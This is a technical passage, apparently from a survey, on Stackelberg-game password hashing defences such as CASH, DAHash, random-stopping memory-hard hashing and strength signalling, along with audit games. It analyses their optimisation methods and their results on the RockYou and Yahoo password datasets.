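The optimum of Goal 2 is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the equilibrium loss if B and k have their equilibrium values, because the program then allows the equilibrium q. A smaller B or k also gives a lower bound, because fewer guesses crack fewer passwords and the cap allows more distributions when k is smaller. In the one-password game, for example, B = 1 gives 65%, which is below the true 75%. But an operator who does not know the equilibrium cannot tell which programs give valid bounds.

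Blocki and Datta call Algorithm 4 a heuristic and do not prove that its loss is within a fixed multiple of the equilibrium loss (an approximation ratio).

### A lower bound from the attacker's profit

*Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* recommends replacing the follower's optimality condition with a weaker, tractable one rather than dropping it. The password game has such a condition, but Blocki and Datta do not use it. For a fixed k, let u be the minimum, over all allowed q, of the attacker's maximum profit. The server can compute u in polynomial time because this minimisation is a convex problem.

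If u is positive, the attacker always attacks and pays for at least one guess. The expected reward, which is v times the share cracked, must therefore cover at least u and k:

share cracked ≥ (u + k)/v.

In the one-password game, u is 0.05, so the server must lose at least 1.05/1.4, or 75%. The search found a distribution with which it loses 76.7%. An operator could therefore prove, without knowing the optimum, that the result is within two percentage points of the best possible with k = 1.

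The bound is sometimes looser. In the two-value example with k = 3/4 and v = 1.51, it is only 50%, although the attacker cracks every password. At v = 10 it rises to 92.5%.

To cover every k, the operator can divide the range of k into short intervals. In each interval, the operator computes u with the lowest k in the cap and the highest k in the attacker's costs. Both choices favour the server, so u can only come out too low. With the lowest k in the formula, the bound then holds throughout the interval, and the smallest bound over all intervals holds for Goal 1 as a whole. (If u is zero or less in some interval, this smallest bound is zero.)

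### Comparing different hash costs

Step 2 of Algorithm 4 compares programs with different values of k. The result depends on whether B is a number of guesses, as in the main text of Blocki and Datta's paper, or an amount of work, as in the appendix.

Comparing values of k at equal numbers of guesses favours a low k. Lowering k makes guesses cheaper without giving the attacker more of them, while the cap allows the server more distributions. If the list includes a k low enough to allow the uniform distribution, no other distribution can have a lower P. This is because F_B is convex and does not change when the probabilities in q are reordered, so averaging q over all possible orders, which gives the uniform distribution, cannot increase F_B. The comparison therefore never gives the server a reason to prefer the uneven distributions that CASH makes possible.

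The budgets in Blocki and Datta's experiments are multiples of C_max, which suggests that their software measured work. But comparing at equal work can also miss the best k, as it does in the two-value game at v = 1.48.

| k | q | P for one guess | P for 1.5 units of work | Deters attacks up to v = | Cracked at v = 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | (1/2, 1/2) | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.44 | 100% |
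| 3/4 | (2/3, 1/3) | 44.4% | 66.7% | 1.50 | 0% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.33 | 100% |

If the attacker gets one guess for every value of k, Algorithm 3 chooses k = 2/3, and the server loses every password. If the attacker gets 1.5 units of work instead, all three values of k tie, and the algorithm keeps whichever comes last in the list. In either case, Algorithm 4 checks only the chosen pair against the profit-seeking attacker, so the procedure may miss k = 3/4, at which the server loses no passwords.

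The operator can avoid this problem by checking the result for every k. For RockYou, each check requires sorting about 100,000 blocks once, so a few hundred checks are feasible.

Raising k as far as the cap allows before each check also helps. With k = 2/3 and B = 2, for instance, the solver may return (2/3, 1/3) instead of the uniform distribution, because both have P = 2/3. The average login then uses only 8/9 of the cap. Raising k to 3/4 brings the average up to the cap and deters attacks up to v = 1.5 instead of 1.33.

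### Gaps in the lists

Blocki and Datta tried eleven budgets, from 50,000 to 100 million times C_max. Seven of them are between 10 and 30 million, and only one, at 1 million, is between 50,000 and 10 million. If the best distribution comes from a budget of 300,000 times C_max, the search will miss it. An operator can test whether the list was too coarse by adding budgets on either side of the one that gave the best result and checking whether the loss falls noticeably.

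The range of useful values for k is easier to determine. Because q is in non-increasing order, the average t is never higher than under the uniform distribution. A server that uses the whole cap therefore never needs a lower k than it would under the uniform distribution. With m = 50 and no typing errors, the search only has to cover values of k from about 0.039 C_max to C_max. Fewer than 70 values are enough if each is 5% larger than the last.

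### Small errors near a tie

Ties between the attacker's best replies matter when Algorithm 4 checks a distribution against a profit-seeking attacker, though not in Goal 2. The algorithm keeps the distribution with the lowest loss at the estimated v, even if the attacker would almost be willing to keep guessing. If v is slightly higher than the estimate, the attacker may make many more guesses.

The theorem of Bulinski and colleagues on ties in finite games is a reason to check whether Algorithm 4 ends at a tie, although the theorem does not prove that the algorithm will.

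With real passwords, the jump at a tie can be large. Of RockYou's 32.6 million users, 11.9 million, more than a third, have a password that no one else uses. Under the uniform distribution, all guesses at these passwords are equally likely to be right, so the attacker makes either all of them or none. When v reaches the value at which the attacker is willing to make them, the server's loss rises by more than a third of all accounts.

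Bulinski and colleagues advise leaders in this position to consider robust methods. One such method assumes that, among the replies whose profit is within δ of the best, the follower chooses the one that is worst for the leader. They warn that these methods do not scale to large games, but in the password game this one is easy to apply to a given q and k. During the usual scan through the sorted blocks, the server looks for the largest block-end limit that gives a profit within δ of the best.

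In the five-value example with v = 5/3, moving one percentage point of probability from the value 1 to the value 2 reduced the loss to 36.8%. With δ = 0.01, the robust check gives a loss of 55.3%, because an attacker who makes the second guess gives up only about 0.007 in profit.

The operator can also repeat the scan for several values of v without sorting again, because the order of the guesses does not depend on v. An attacker with a higher v never stops earlier, so the loss at the highest plausible v is an upper bound on the loss at any lower v. An operator who uses that value in steps 1 and 3 of Algorithm 4 gets the candidate with the lowest such bound, though another candidate may lose fewer passwords if the true v is lower.

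## Tests on the RockYou and Yahoo password data

Blocki and Datta tested Algorithm 4 on two large sets of real passwords. At some high values of v, its distributions reduced the number of cracked passwords by up to 50% compared with the uniform distribution and by up to 56% compared with an ordinary hash, with the same average amount of server computation. These gains depend heavily on how the tests treat passwords chosen by only one user in the data.

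### The data and the design

RockYou stored its users' passwords without hashing them, so the 2009 leak exposed them in readable form. The researcher Joseph Bonneau collected the Yahoo data with the company's permission, counting how many users shared each password. The published file leaves out the passwords, but Algorithm 4 needs only the counts. Blocki, Datta and Bonneau made the file differentially private by changing the counts slightly at random, so that it reveals almost nothing about any one user. The changes are very small compared with the total of about 70 million accounts.

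Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, list the exact sizes.

| | RockYou | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 32,603,388 | 69,301,337 |
| Distinct passwords | 14,344,391 | 33,895,873 |
| Passwords with one user | 11,884,632 | 29,452,171 |
| Share of accounts with such a password | 36.5% | 42.5% |

Blocki and Datta set m to 50, used the tolerance and budgets already described, and ran the tests with 100%, 95% and 90% of logins correct. In each test they compared three schemes under the same cap: an ordinary hash with k = C_max, the uniform distribution with the highest k the cap allows, and the q and k from Algorithm 4.

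The tests used each password's share of the accounts as its true probability. The simulated attacker therefore had a list of every password in the file, in the right order, and no user had a password outside the list.

### Where the gain lies

The counts indicate where on the curves an uneven distribution can help most. (The calculations in this part are not from Blocki and Datta's paper.)

With an ordinary hash, an attacker who has tried every RockYou password with three or more users has cracked about 55% of accounts. Searching the rest of the list takes about 6.1 million more hashes on average. Once v passes 6.1 million times C_max, this search becomes profitable, and the loss jumps from 55% to 100%.

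The uniform distribution has the same jump at a higher v. With m = 50 and no typing errors, fully testing a wrong password costs 1.96 times C_max, so v must be 1.96 times as high for the attacker to crack the same share of passwords. Typing errors reduce this factor to 1.87 when 95% of logins are correct and to 1.79 when 90% are. The table shows the v, in millions of C_max, at which the attacker cracks every password.

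| | Ordinary hash | Uniform, 100% correct | Uniform, 95% correct | Uniform, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockYou | 6.1 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| Yahoo | 14.9 | 29.2 | 27.8 | 26.6 |

An uneven distribution can protect many accounts when v is just above these values. Suppose v is 12 million times C_max for the RockYou passwords, and the server gives the value 1 a probability of 0.1 and divides the rest equally among the other 49 values. The average t falls from 25.5 to 23.5, so k can rise by about 9%. The attacker tries the value 1 for every password, but tries the other values only for passwords with at least three users. The server loses about 60% of its passwords, whereas it would lose all of them with the uniform distribution.

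This distribution was picked by hand, and Algorithm 4 can search for a better one. Blocki and Datta seem to have looked closely at the same region, where most of their budgets lie. In one of their Yahoo examples, where 95% of logins are correct, they tune q for a v of 29 million times C_max, slightly above the point where the attacker cracks every password under the uniform distribution.

At very high v, no distribution helps much. An attacker can try the value 1 with every password on the list, then the value 2 with every password, and so on. If the account's secret value is t, this takes at most t guesses per listed password. The cap keeps the average of t·k at or below C_max, so the whole search costs at most C_max times the number of distinct passwords, or 14.3 million times C_max for RockYou. The attacker's best reply must earn at least as much as this search, so the server loses at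 least

1 − 14.3 million × C_max / v

of its passwords, whatever q and k it chooses. At 100 million times C_max, the largest budget in the tests, that is 86%. At the other extreme, when v is below roughly 100 times C_max, even "123456" is not worth guessing against an ordinary hash, so there is nothing to gain.

The tests compare the three schemes only with one another, not with the equilibrium, so they do not show how many more passwords the best q and k would protect.

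### Tuning for the wrong value or the wrong passwords

Blocki and Datta also tested distributions tuned for an incorrect v. These almost always did slightly better than the uniform distribution, and both did much better than an ordinary hash. A server that misjudges v therefore keeps most of its advantage over an ordinary hash.

Such misjudgements are likely. Blocki and Datta advise operators to look up black-market prices for similar accounts, since a bank password is worth more than a Twitter password. They suggest $30 divided by the cost of a hash as a reasonable upper bound on v. At their typical C_max, prices of $4 to $30 put v between 4 million and 30 million times C_max. For the RockYou passwords, this range includes both the value at which an attacker cracks every password under an ordinary hash and the value at which the same happens under the uniform distribution.

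In another pair of tests, they tuned q on one dataset and used it to protect the passwords in the other, with 95% of logins correct. The tuned distributions again did much better than an ordinary hash, and slightly better than the uniform distribution over most of the range. But when they tuned q on RockYou and tested it on Yahoo, the uniform distribution lost 15% fewer passwords in one part of the range.

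The sizes of the two files probably explain this. When v is between about 11 and 28 million times C_max, the RockYou counts imply that the attacker would crack every password under the uniform distribution. A server that relies on those counts therefore makes some values of t more likely, which gives the attacker better first guesses but protects the remaining passwords. With the Yahoo passwords, the uniform distribution would still have deterred the attacker from searching the whole list, so the server gives the attacker better first guesses unnecessarily.

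Oddly, in one part of the same test's curve, the attacker also cracked fewer passwords as v rose. At the higher v, Algorithm 4 had switched to a different distribution, which happened to protect the Yahoo passwords better. Such a drop could not happen with the correct password probabilities. The candidate distributions do not depend on v, and under each one the attacker cracks at least as many passwords when v is higher, so the lowest number cracked among them cannot fall.

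Blocki and Datta recommend the uniform distribution for operators who are very unsure about v or about their users' passwords, because it never does worse than an ordinary hash. Operators can reduce their uncertainty about the passwords by collecting counts from their own users, as Bonneau did at Yahoo.

### Passwords that occur only once

In the tests, a password that only one user in the RockYou file chose has a probability of 1 in 32.6 million. Blocki and Datta point out that this estimate can be far too high. The true probability of guessing a password of 20 random upper- and lower-case letters, for example, is at most about 1 in 2 × 10³⁴.

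The tests wrongly give zero probability to passwords missing from the RockYou file. Good–Turing estimation puts their total probability at about 36.5%, the share of accounts whose password no other account uses. The estimate assumes that a new user's password is about as likely to be missing from the file as a randomly chosen account's password is to be unused by any other account.

The same reasoning works for passwords that do appear. If N_f is the number of passwords with exactly f users and N is the number of accounts, the total probability of the passwords with f users is about

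(f + 1)·N_{f+1} / N.

Bai and Blocki calculated these estimates for nine datasets. The table compares them with the probabilities that the tests used.

| Users in the file | RockYou, in the tests | RockYou, Good–Turing | Yahoo, in the tests | Yahoo, Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36.5% | 0% | 42.5% |
| One | 36.5% | 8.1% | 42.5% | 6.5% |
| Two | 8.1% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Three or more | 55.4% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 47.9% |

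The tests therefore overestimate the total probability of passwords that only one user chose, by a factor of about 4.5 for RockYou and about 6.5 for Yahoo. These passwords cause the jump to 100%.

Bai and Blocki use the estimates to mark the unreliable parts of their graphs. Red shading means that the curve may be wrong by ten percentage points. It begins once the attacker starts cracking passwords whose estimated error is that large, which for RockYou and Yahoo happens at the passwords that only one user chose. The best result for Bai and Blocki's scheme is also in a doubtful region. By the same rule, CASH's results just above the jump would be red.

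The correction makes a large difference in the example with v at 12 million times C_max. If the probabilities follow the Good–Turing estimates and passwords with the same number of users are equally likely, the uniform distribution loses about 50% of accounts instead of 100%, because the attacker no longer gains by searching the rare passwords. The uneven distribution loses about 49% instead of 60%, so its advantage shrinks from 40 percentage points to about one.

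This does not prove that CASH's true gain is small at every v. A different q might do better with the corrected probabilities, and the gain might appear at a higher v. Good–Turing estimation cannot settle this, because it gives the total probability of the missing passwords but not how many there are.

Blocki and Liu obtained firmer results by calculating bounds that hold with at least 99% confidence. For large numbers of guesses, they used linear programs to find which password distributions consistent with the observed counts let an attacker crack the most and the fewest passwords. Their method assumes that users chose their passwords independently, and it can detect some violations of this assumption. It rejected a LinkedIn dataset that contained more passwords than email addresses, but not RockYou or Yahoo.

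If an attacker tests 262,144 passwords on each Yahoo account, the true share of accounts cracked is between 34.1% and 35.6%, so the original counts are reliable for that number of guesses. At 67.1 million guesses per account, the true share is between 61.8% and 77.7%, but the estimate from the counts is 100%. For RockYou, the true share is at most 87% at 33.5 million guesses per account.

The Yahoo bound also limits how many accounts a profit-seeking attacker can crack. After the attacker has tried 67.1 million passwords, at least 22.3% of accounts are still uncracked. Under the uniform distribution with no typing errors, the attacker has by then spent at least 29.3 million times C_max per account on average. That exceeds the value of a password when v is 29.2 million times C_max, so the attacker must stop earlier and cracks at most 78% of accounts. The original counts give a predicted loss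 of 100% of accounts for the uniform distribution at this v, which makes any alternative look better by comparison.

### What the attacker knows

Real cracking software cracks far fewer passwords than the attacker in the model, who knows exactly how popular every password is. On a dataset from the hosting service 000webhost, the best software that Blocki and Liu considered cracked at most 14% of passwords with about 8.4 million guesses per account. An attacker who knew the true probabilities would crack at least 39%.

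Blocki and Liu defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that designers should assume the attacker will eventually know how a system works. Cracking software improves, so a defence designed for today's software might need replacing when a better program appears. Attackers also learn from the passwords they crack. In a test on passwords from the game site Neopets, attackers made 524,288 guesses per account. An attacker who built a list from ten million known passwords cracked about 11 percentage points more of the remaining passwords than an attacker who had one million.

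This argument supports planning for an attacker who knows the true probabilities, but not using the counts in one file as those probabilities, because that also assumes no user has a password outside the file.

### What equal cost leaves out

Comparing schemes at the same average server cost also ignores the limit on how long a login may take. Bai and Blocki argue that this limit matters for memory-hard functions, whose cost can grow with the square of their running time because a longer computation also uses more memory. Suppose a login may take at most one second, and the server must be able to test 50 possible pepper values in that time. Each hash can then run for only a fiftieth of a second, so it costs 1/2500 as much as a one-second hash. Testing all 50 values therefore costs the attacker a fiftieth as much as computing one one-second hash. Bai and Blocki conclude that, in most situations,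 a server should use a memory-hard function without pepper.

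## Later password defences that use black-box search

CASH is difficult to combine with memory-hard functions such as Argon2, because fitting m secret values into the time allowed for a login makes a password m times cheaper to test than one long hash would. Blocki and other researchers at Purdue University therefore designed three defences that avoid this problem. In each, the server still commits first and a profit-seeking attacker replies, but the researchers replaced the linear program for choosing the server's strategy with black-box search. This method only evaluates the loss at trial points and cannot guarantee that it will find the lowest loss.

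### A hash cost for each strength group

In DAHash, the server divides passwords into groups by popularity, such as weak, medium and strong, and gives each group its own hash cost. At login, the server works out the group from the typed password, so it computes only one hash. It never stores the hash cost, because a thief who found it with the salt could rule out every password in the other groups without hashing them.

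The scheme moves work to the passwords where it can change the attacker's decision. No affordable hash protects "123456", and a long random password needs little help. The server chooses the group costs to minimise the share of passwords cracked, subject to three conditions:

- the average login costs at most C_max;
- no group's cost is below a minimum, which Bai and Blocki set at a tenth of C_max;
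- the attacker makes the most profitable list of guesses.

The attacker ranks passwords by probability divided by cost. Suppose one user in 1,000 chose a particular weak password that costs 2.8 to test, and one in 10,000 chose a particular medium password that costs 0.1. The ratios are 1/2,800 and 1/1,000, so the attacker tries the rarer password first. The attacker then scans the sorted classes for the best place to stop, as in CASH.

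The third condition makes the server's loss jump, as it does in Goal 1. Bai and Blocki search for good costs with BITEOPT, a free evolutionary solver:

1. Propose several lists of group costs.
2. Compute the attacker's best reply to each, and record the share cracked.
3. Use the results to produce a new set of candidates.
4. After 10,000 iterations, return the best list found.

The solver can jump over flat stretches where a local search would stop. It also minimises the server's actual loss instead of a substitute. But it gives no lower bound on that loss, so the operator cannot tell how much better another choice might be. This is a minor problem with three groups. If the server uses the whole cap, it has only two costs to choose, and a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points to check.

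A linear program would still have been possible for a budget-limited attacker, though Bai and Blocki do not discuss one. Suppose the attacker will spend at most W on an account. In the compact program for CASH, θ was the probability of the last guess the attacker could afford. Here θ is that guess's probability per unit of cost, and the program becomes

minimise W·θ + the sum of nᵢ·sᵢ
subject to sᵢ ≥ pᵢ − θ·k_g for every class i, where k_g is the cost for its group,

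with θ and all the sᵢ non-negative. The server can treat each product θ·k_g as a single variable w_g. The cap then requires the average of w_g over users to be at most θ·C_max, and the minimum cost requires w_g ≥ θ·k_min. Everything is linear, and the server recovers each group's cost as w_g/θ. (The program lets the attacker test a fraction of one password, which hardly matters in a large file.) However, the operator would again have to guess which budget leads to a good answer against a profit-seeking attacker.

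Bai and Blocki tested DAHash on nine datasets, with roughly equal numbers of users in each group. Outside the region identified as unreliable using Good–Turing estimates, it protected up to 15% of users' passwords from being cracked, compared with an ordinary hash that required the same average computation.

For higher values of v, the DAHash paper estimated password probabilities from cracking software. It drew 12,500 passwords from a dataset, used a guessing service to estimate how many attempts the best of several cracking programs would need for each, and fitted a distribution to the results. The hashing costs were tuned on one such distribution and tested on another. DAHash then saved up to 20%. A better cracking program would change these distributions. Using five groups instead of three added little in either set of tests.

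On the RockYou data, the best division of hashing work among passwords depended heavily on v. For much of the range from v = 4,000 C_max to v = 100,000 C_max, the server used about 3 C_max of work on each weak password and close to the minimum on the others. At around v = 700,000 C_max, when the attacker was about to crack the whole weak group, the server began moving work to the medium group, and later to the strong one. At very high v, it returned to using equal work for every password because it could no longer protect any group.

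A user might choose a weak password on purpose if the server protected it better than a strong one. Bai and Blocki could have added a constraint to prevent this but saw no need, because the attacker in their tests cracked every weak password before any medium one. DAHash also lacks the advantage of pepper, because the attacker needs only as much computation to reject a wrong password as the server would need to accept that password if it were correct.

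### Random stopping points

Cost-asymmetric memory-hard hashing restores that advantage. It builds on the halting puzzles that Xavier Boyen proposed in 2007. A memory-hard function computes a long chain of values, each from earlier ones. The server stops at a secret random point and stores the value at that point, but does not record where it stopped. At login it runs the chain until a value matches. Because all the stopping points lie on one chain, the chain can use all the time available for a login, and reaching time t costs t² in suitable units.

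The attacker can exploit the cheap early part of the chain. If all stopping times are equally likely, running a third of the chain costs a ninth as much as running all of it, but succeeds a third of the time. Bai and colleagues give an example with two equally popular passwords and v = 1.45 C_max. An ordinary hash deters the attacker, because cracking the account costs 1.5 C_max on average. Suppose the hash instead has two equally likely stopping points, the second at twice the time of the first, which cost 0.4 and 1.6 C_max to reach. The attacker now earns 0.025 C_max on average by running both passwords to the first point, which cracks half the accounts.

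Boyen recommended making the probability of each time t proportional to 1/t, but assumed that the attacker never gives up. A profit-seeking attacker can do well by giving up early on each password. Suppose users choose evenly among 10,000 passwords, v is 100 C_max and the chain has 1,000 steps. An ordinary hash with the same average cost deters every attack. Against Boyen's distribution, an attacker who runs only seven steps for each password cracks about 35% of accounts. Trying a password then costs 49 units, compared with about 67,000 for the ordinary hash.

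Bai and colleagues therefore space the stopping points so that each adds the same cost. The i-th point comes √i times as late as the first, so reaching four points at times 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 costs a total of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units respectively. If the points are also equally likely, the attacker never abandons a password partway, because each further step costs the same and is more likely to succeed than the last.

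They prove that this uniform version never increases the share cracked. Let R be the share of accounts that the attacker has not yet cracked, and p the probability of the next password. Testing that password costs the attacker R·C_max on average with an ordinary hash. With m uniform stopping points, it costs more by

[(m − 1)/(m + 1)]·(R − p)·C_max,

which is never negative because p cannot exceed R. Every further password costs at least as much as before and brings the same reward, so the attacker never has a reason to go further down the list.

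In the proof, the server's cost includes only correct logins. If a is the share of logins with the correct password, the factor R − p becomes aR − p, which can be negative near the end of the list.

### When sorting no longer gives the best reply

When the probabilities are unequal, the attacker may stop partway through a password. The attacker must compute the first two stopping points before reaching the third, and must start again when returning to an abandoned password. The attacker therefore has to decide how far to take each password, which allows (m + 1)ⁿ plans for n passwords.

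Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker goes from the most to the least popular password. (They say this order is always best, but a quick partial check of a slightly less popular password can be better value for money, as in DAHash.) Once the order is fixed, the attacker's profit is the sum of two parts:

- for every step in the plan, v times its chance of success, minus its cost;
- for every pair of steps in the plan, the earlier step's chance of success times the later step's cost.

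The second part is the money saved when an early success makes later steps unnecessary. It is never negative, so adding a step never makes another step less worthwhile. A local search can therefore build up a plan without adding steps that it would later have to remove:

1. Work down the list of passwords, adding the most profitable number of steps for each, and stop at the first password where no number pays.
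2. Go back and extend any earlier password for which further steps now pay.
3. Repeat until no single extension pays.

Three rounds were always enough in the tests. The resulting plan is always part of the best reply, but it can be incomplete because two extensions may be worthwhile together even when neither is worthwhile alone.

The optimality test checks for such cases. It credits each omitted extension with the savings it would bring if the attacker also took every earlier omitted step. If every extension still loses money, the plan is the best reply; otherwise the test is inconclusive. In the experiments, the plan passed for most values of v.

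The first pass alone does not always find the best reply to the uniform version, although Bai and colleagues state that it does. Suppose two thirds of users choose "123456" and the rest "iloveyou", with m = 2, C_max = 1 and v = 1.5. Fully testing "123456" loses the attacker 0.11, so the search stops with an empty plan. Testing "iloveyou" as well would add 0.17, so the best reply is to crack every account. The optimality test would catch this error. In the 2022 version, Bai and colleagues report checking that the value of the next password falls along the list in their data. That would rule such cases out, but they have no proof that it always falls.

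The paper also gives an exact method for m up to 3. When every step costs the same, the attacker never stops just before a step that is at least as likely to succeed as the step before it. With three stopping points, this leaves at most one worth using before the end, so the attacker can skip a password, stop at that point or finish it. The algorithm tries every possible length for the list, finishes passwords one at a time in order of added profit, and keeps the best plan it finds. For each length, the running time grows with the square of the number of passwords.

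In other cases where the test fails, the profit formula suggests that the best reply can still be found in polynomial time, although Bai and colleagues say that confirming or finding it takes exponential time. Choosing items to maximise their individual values plus non-negative bonuses for pairs is a standard problem that minimum-cut algorithms solve in polynomial time, even if some items require others. With millions of passwords there would be too many pairs to list, so the local search is still more practical.

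### Why optimising the probabilities gained so little

Using the uniform version with m = 99 and a high v, Bai and colleagues saved up to 10% of all passwords compared with an ordinary hash. Fully testing a wrong password takes 2m/(m + 1) times as much work as the average correct login, which is 1.5 for m = 3, 1.75 for m = 7 and 1.98 for m = 99. Going from 3 points to 7 therefore helps about as much as going from 7 to 99.

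They then used BITEOPT to look for better probabilities with m = 3. The solver adds a penalty to the loss of any candidate that violates the cap or whose probabilities do not sum to one. The 2022 version describes the result as "almost identical" to that of the uniform distribution on every dataset.

Blocki and Datta, by contrast, reported that CASH's optimised distributions reduced cracking by up to 50% compared with the uniform distribution. Much of the difference probably comes from passwords that only one user chose, since CASH's largest gains depend on the probabilities of these passwords, which are doubtful. Bai and colleagues report results only up to the point where the attacker starts guessing these passwords, because they do not trust the counts beyond it.

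The optimisation problems also differ in what the server can change. A CASH server can raise k when it makes small values of t more likely, but Bai and colleagues keep the stopping points fixed and change only their probabilities. Suppose a uniform distribution over three stopping points uses the whole cap, while probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would use only 80% of it. With the second distribution, a server that could also move the stopping points could make every step use 25% more resources.

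CASH had 50 values, while this test had three. The solver may also have missed a better distribution, though this is less likely with only two free probabilities. The result is good evidence that tuning three fixed stopping points is not worthwhile for these datasets, but it does not establish this for 50 values or movable points.

Bai and colleagues recommend the uniform version because it needs no estimate of v or of the password probabilities, and a wrong estimate could increase cracking. Simplicity also matters because developers already have to set Argon2's memory, number of passes and parallelism. Tippe and Berner cite user studies in which many developers struggled to implement even basic password hashing correctly.

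### Signals about password strength

In *Password Strength Signaling*, Bai, Blocki and Harsha (2020) keep the hash function unchanged and have the server store a random signal beside each hash. The probability of each signal depends on the password's strength. The server never uses the signal at login. The signal is meant only for a thief, to persuade them to give up on some accounts.

Suppose half of users choose the most popular password, a quarter the next, an eighth the one after, and so on. Each guess costs k, and a cracked password is worth v = 2.1k. Finding a password costs 2k on average, so the attacker cracks every account. Now suppose the server gives signal 0 to a random half of the accounts with the most popular password, and signal 1 to all other accounts. The attacker cracks the accounts with signal 0, a quarter of the total, with one guess each. Among the accounts with signal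 1, the most popular password has a share of one third, and a full search costs about 2.33k on average, which is more than v. Stopping the search earlier would also lose money, so the attacker leaves these accounts alone. The signal therefore reduces the share of accounts cracked from 100% to 25%.

The signal helps only because the game is not zero-sum. An attacker with a fixed number of guesses per account could ignore the signal, so it could never reduce that attacker's success. The best signal against such an attacker therefore reveals nothing, so the substitute problem behind CASH is useless here.

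Bai and colleagues use 11 strength levels and three signals. The server chooses the probability of each signal at each level, so there are 22 free probabilities. For each candidate set of probabilities, the attacker updates the password probabilities after each signal, re-sorts the passwords and chooses a guess limit. Unlike Blocki and Datta's algorithm, theirs breaks ties against the server. BITEOPT again runs for 10,000 iterations. A grid check is impractical because even three values for each free probability would give 31 billion candidates.

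Signalling reduced the share of Neopets passwords cracked from 44.6% to 36.9% when v was 5 million times C_max. The share fell only to 39.1% when the server had to estimate the password probabilities from noisy counts. With probabilities based on cracking software and v at 60 million times C_max, the share cracked fell from 52.2% to 40%. Signals could also deter guessing through the login page if the attacker must solve a CAPTCHA after each wrong attempt. In one test of this, the share cracked fell from 20.4% to 15.3%.

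The signals stayed useful when the estimate of v was wrong by a factor of about two, but a much worse estimate could increase cracking. Some users lose from the scheme because their signal leads the attacker to crack a password that would otherwise have been safe. These users made up no more than 4% of the total in most tests, and more users gained than lost in every test. Bai and colleagues call the scheme a proof of concept and suggest letting users opt out or penalising signals that harm individual users.

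| Defence | What the solver chose | Free numbers | Attacker's reply | Most passwords saved compared with an ordinary hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAHash, three groups | Hash cost for each group | 2, if the server uses the whole cap | Sort by probability per unit of cost | 15%, or 20% with probabilities from cracking software (best result for three or five groups) |
| Random stopping points, m = 3 | Probability of each point | 2 | Local search and optimality test | 10%, with m = 99 and no solver |
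| Signals | Probability of each signal at each strength level | 22 | Sort again for each signal | About 8%, or 12% with probabilities from cracking software |

### Linear programs for an uncertain budget

*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) returns to linear programming for a related problem, in which a defender chooses among encryption algorithms that differ in processor time, memory use and resistance to known attacks. It solves the game with ordinary linear-programming software, whether the attacker's budget is known or uncertain. When the budget is uncertain, the defender minimises the maximum regret, which is the largest gap between its result and the best it could have achieved had it known the budget.

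A password server could use the same idea to choose one q for several guess limits. For a fixed k, it would first solve Goal 2 for each limit B, then solve another linear program to minimise the largest amount by which F_B(q) exceeds the optimum for that B.

In the one-password game with three values, k = 1 and a cap of 1.44, the lowest possible loss is 56% if the attacker gets one guess and 85.3% if the attacker gets two. A distribution tuned for one of these guess limits loses 14.7 percentage points more than necessary under the other. The distribution (0.633, 0.293, 0.073) loses 7.3 points more than necessary under each limit.

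## Other ways to make defender-attacker games tractable

Blocki and Datta made the password game tractable by fixing the attacker's budget, but they have no proof that the result is close to the equilibrium. Researchers studying other security games have proved guarantees, usually because the attacker has few possible replies or because a single variable causes the difficulty.

### Fixing one variable

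*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organisation that checks its own staff. For example, a hospital has n patient records and can check only one for improper access. It commits to a probability of checking each record and to a fine x, between 0 and 1, for an employee it catches. The employee sees this policy and opens the record that is most rewarding under it. Fines also hurt the hospital, because employees are less productive when they are fearful.

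The employee has only n replies, so the hospital can solve one program per reply, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's method. However, the expected fine is a probability times x, and both are variables, so the constraints are quadratic and the programs are no longer convex.

Suppose there are two records. Reading a celebrity's record is worth 2.4 to the employee and reading an ordinary patient's is worth 2. Getting caught costs the employee 1 plus the fine. If the hospital checks the celebrity's record with probability c and the other with probability o = 1 − c, the employee prefers the celebrity's record when

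(c − o)(1 + x) ≤ 0.4.

The policies c = 0.7 with no fine and c = 0.6 with x = 1 both just meet this condition. Their average, c = 0.65 with x = 0.5, gives 0.45 and violates the condition, so the set of allowed policies is not convex.

Now suppose that undetected snooping costs the hospital 3 for the celebrity and 1 for the ordinary patient, detected snooping costs nothing, and a fine of x costs 0.1x. If the employee opens the celebrity's record, the hospital loses at least 0.9. It does better by checking that record just often enough to make the employee choose the other one. This requires c − o = 0.4/(1 + x), and the hospital's loss is then

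0.5 + 0.2/(1 + x) + 0.1x.

The loss is 0.7 at x = 0 and x = 1 and reaches its minimum of about 0.683 at x = √2 − 1.

The general algorithm also reduces the problem to one variable, x. If the hospital checks some record more than it needs to keep the employee away, it can move the surplus to the record it expects the employee to open. At an optimum with a positive fine, each of the other records is therefore either checked just enough to keep the employee away or never checked. Sorting the records by their value to the employee leaves at most n patterns of unchecked records. For each pattern, the hospital's payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in x, and the algorithm compares the payoff at the points where its slope is zero and at the ends of the allowed range of x.

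The best fine can be irrational, as in the example, so a computer may only approximate it. Blocki and colleagues prove that their algorithm solves each of the n programs to within any chosen error ε in time O(n⁵K + n⁴ log(1/ε)), where K is the number of bits in each input. For a given n, each extra decimal digit of accuracy therefore adds a fixed amount of work.

A simpler method is to try a grid of values for the fine x, since each program is linear once x is fixed. The 2013 paper rejects this because a very high cost per unit of fine could require exponentially small grid steps. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, use the grid but treat the number of bits in the inputs as fixed, because nobody knows the payoffs very precisely. They prove that the error is then at most proportional to the grid step, provided either that the best fine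 is not close to zero or that an employee loses something by being caught even without a fine. In the two-record example, trying x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on gives a loss within 0.00002 of the optimum.

The proof rounds the best fine up to the next grid value and slightly reduces the checks on the record that the employee is meant to open, so that the employee still prefers it. These changes affect the hospital's payoff very little. A binary search would need fewer linear programs but can miss the optimum, because the defender's payoff can have several peaks as x changes. The 2014 paper gives an example of this with seven targets.

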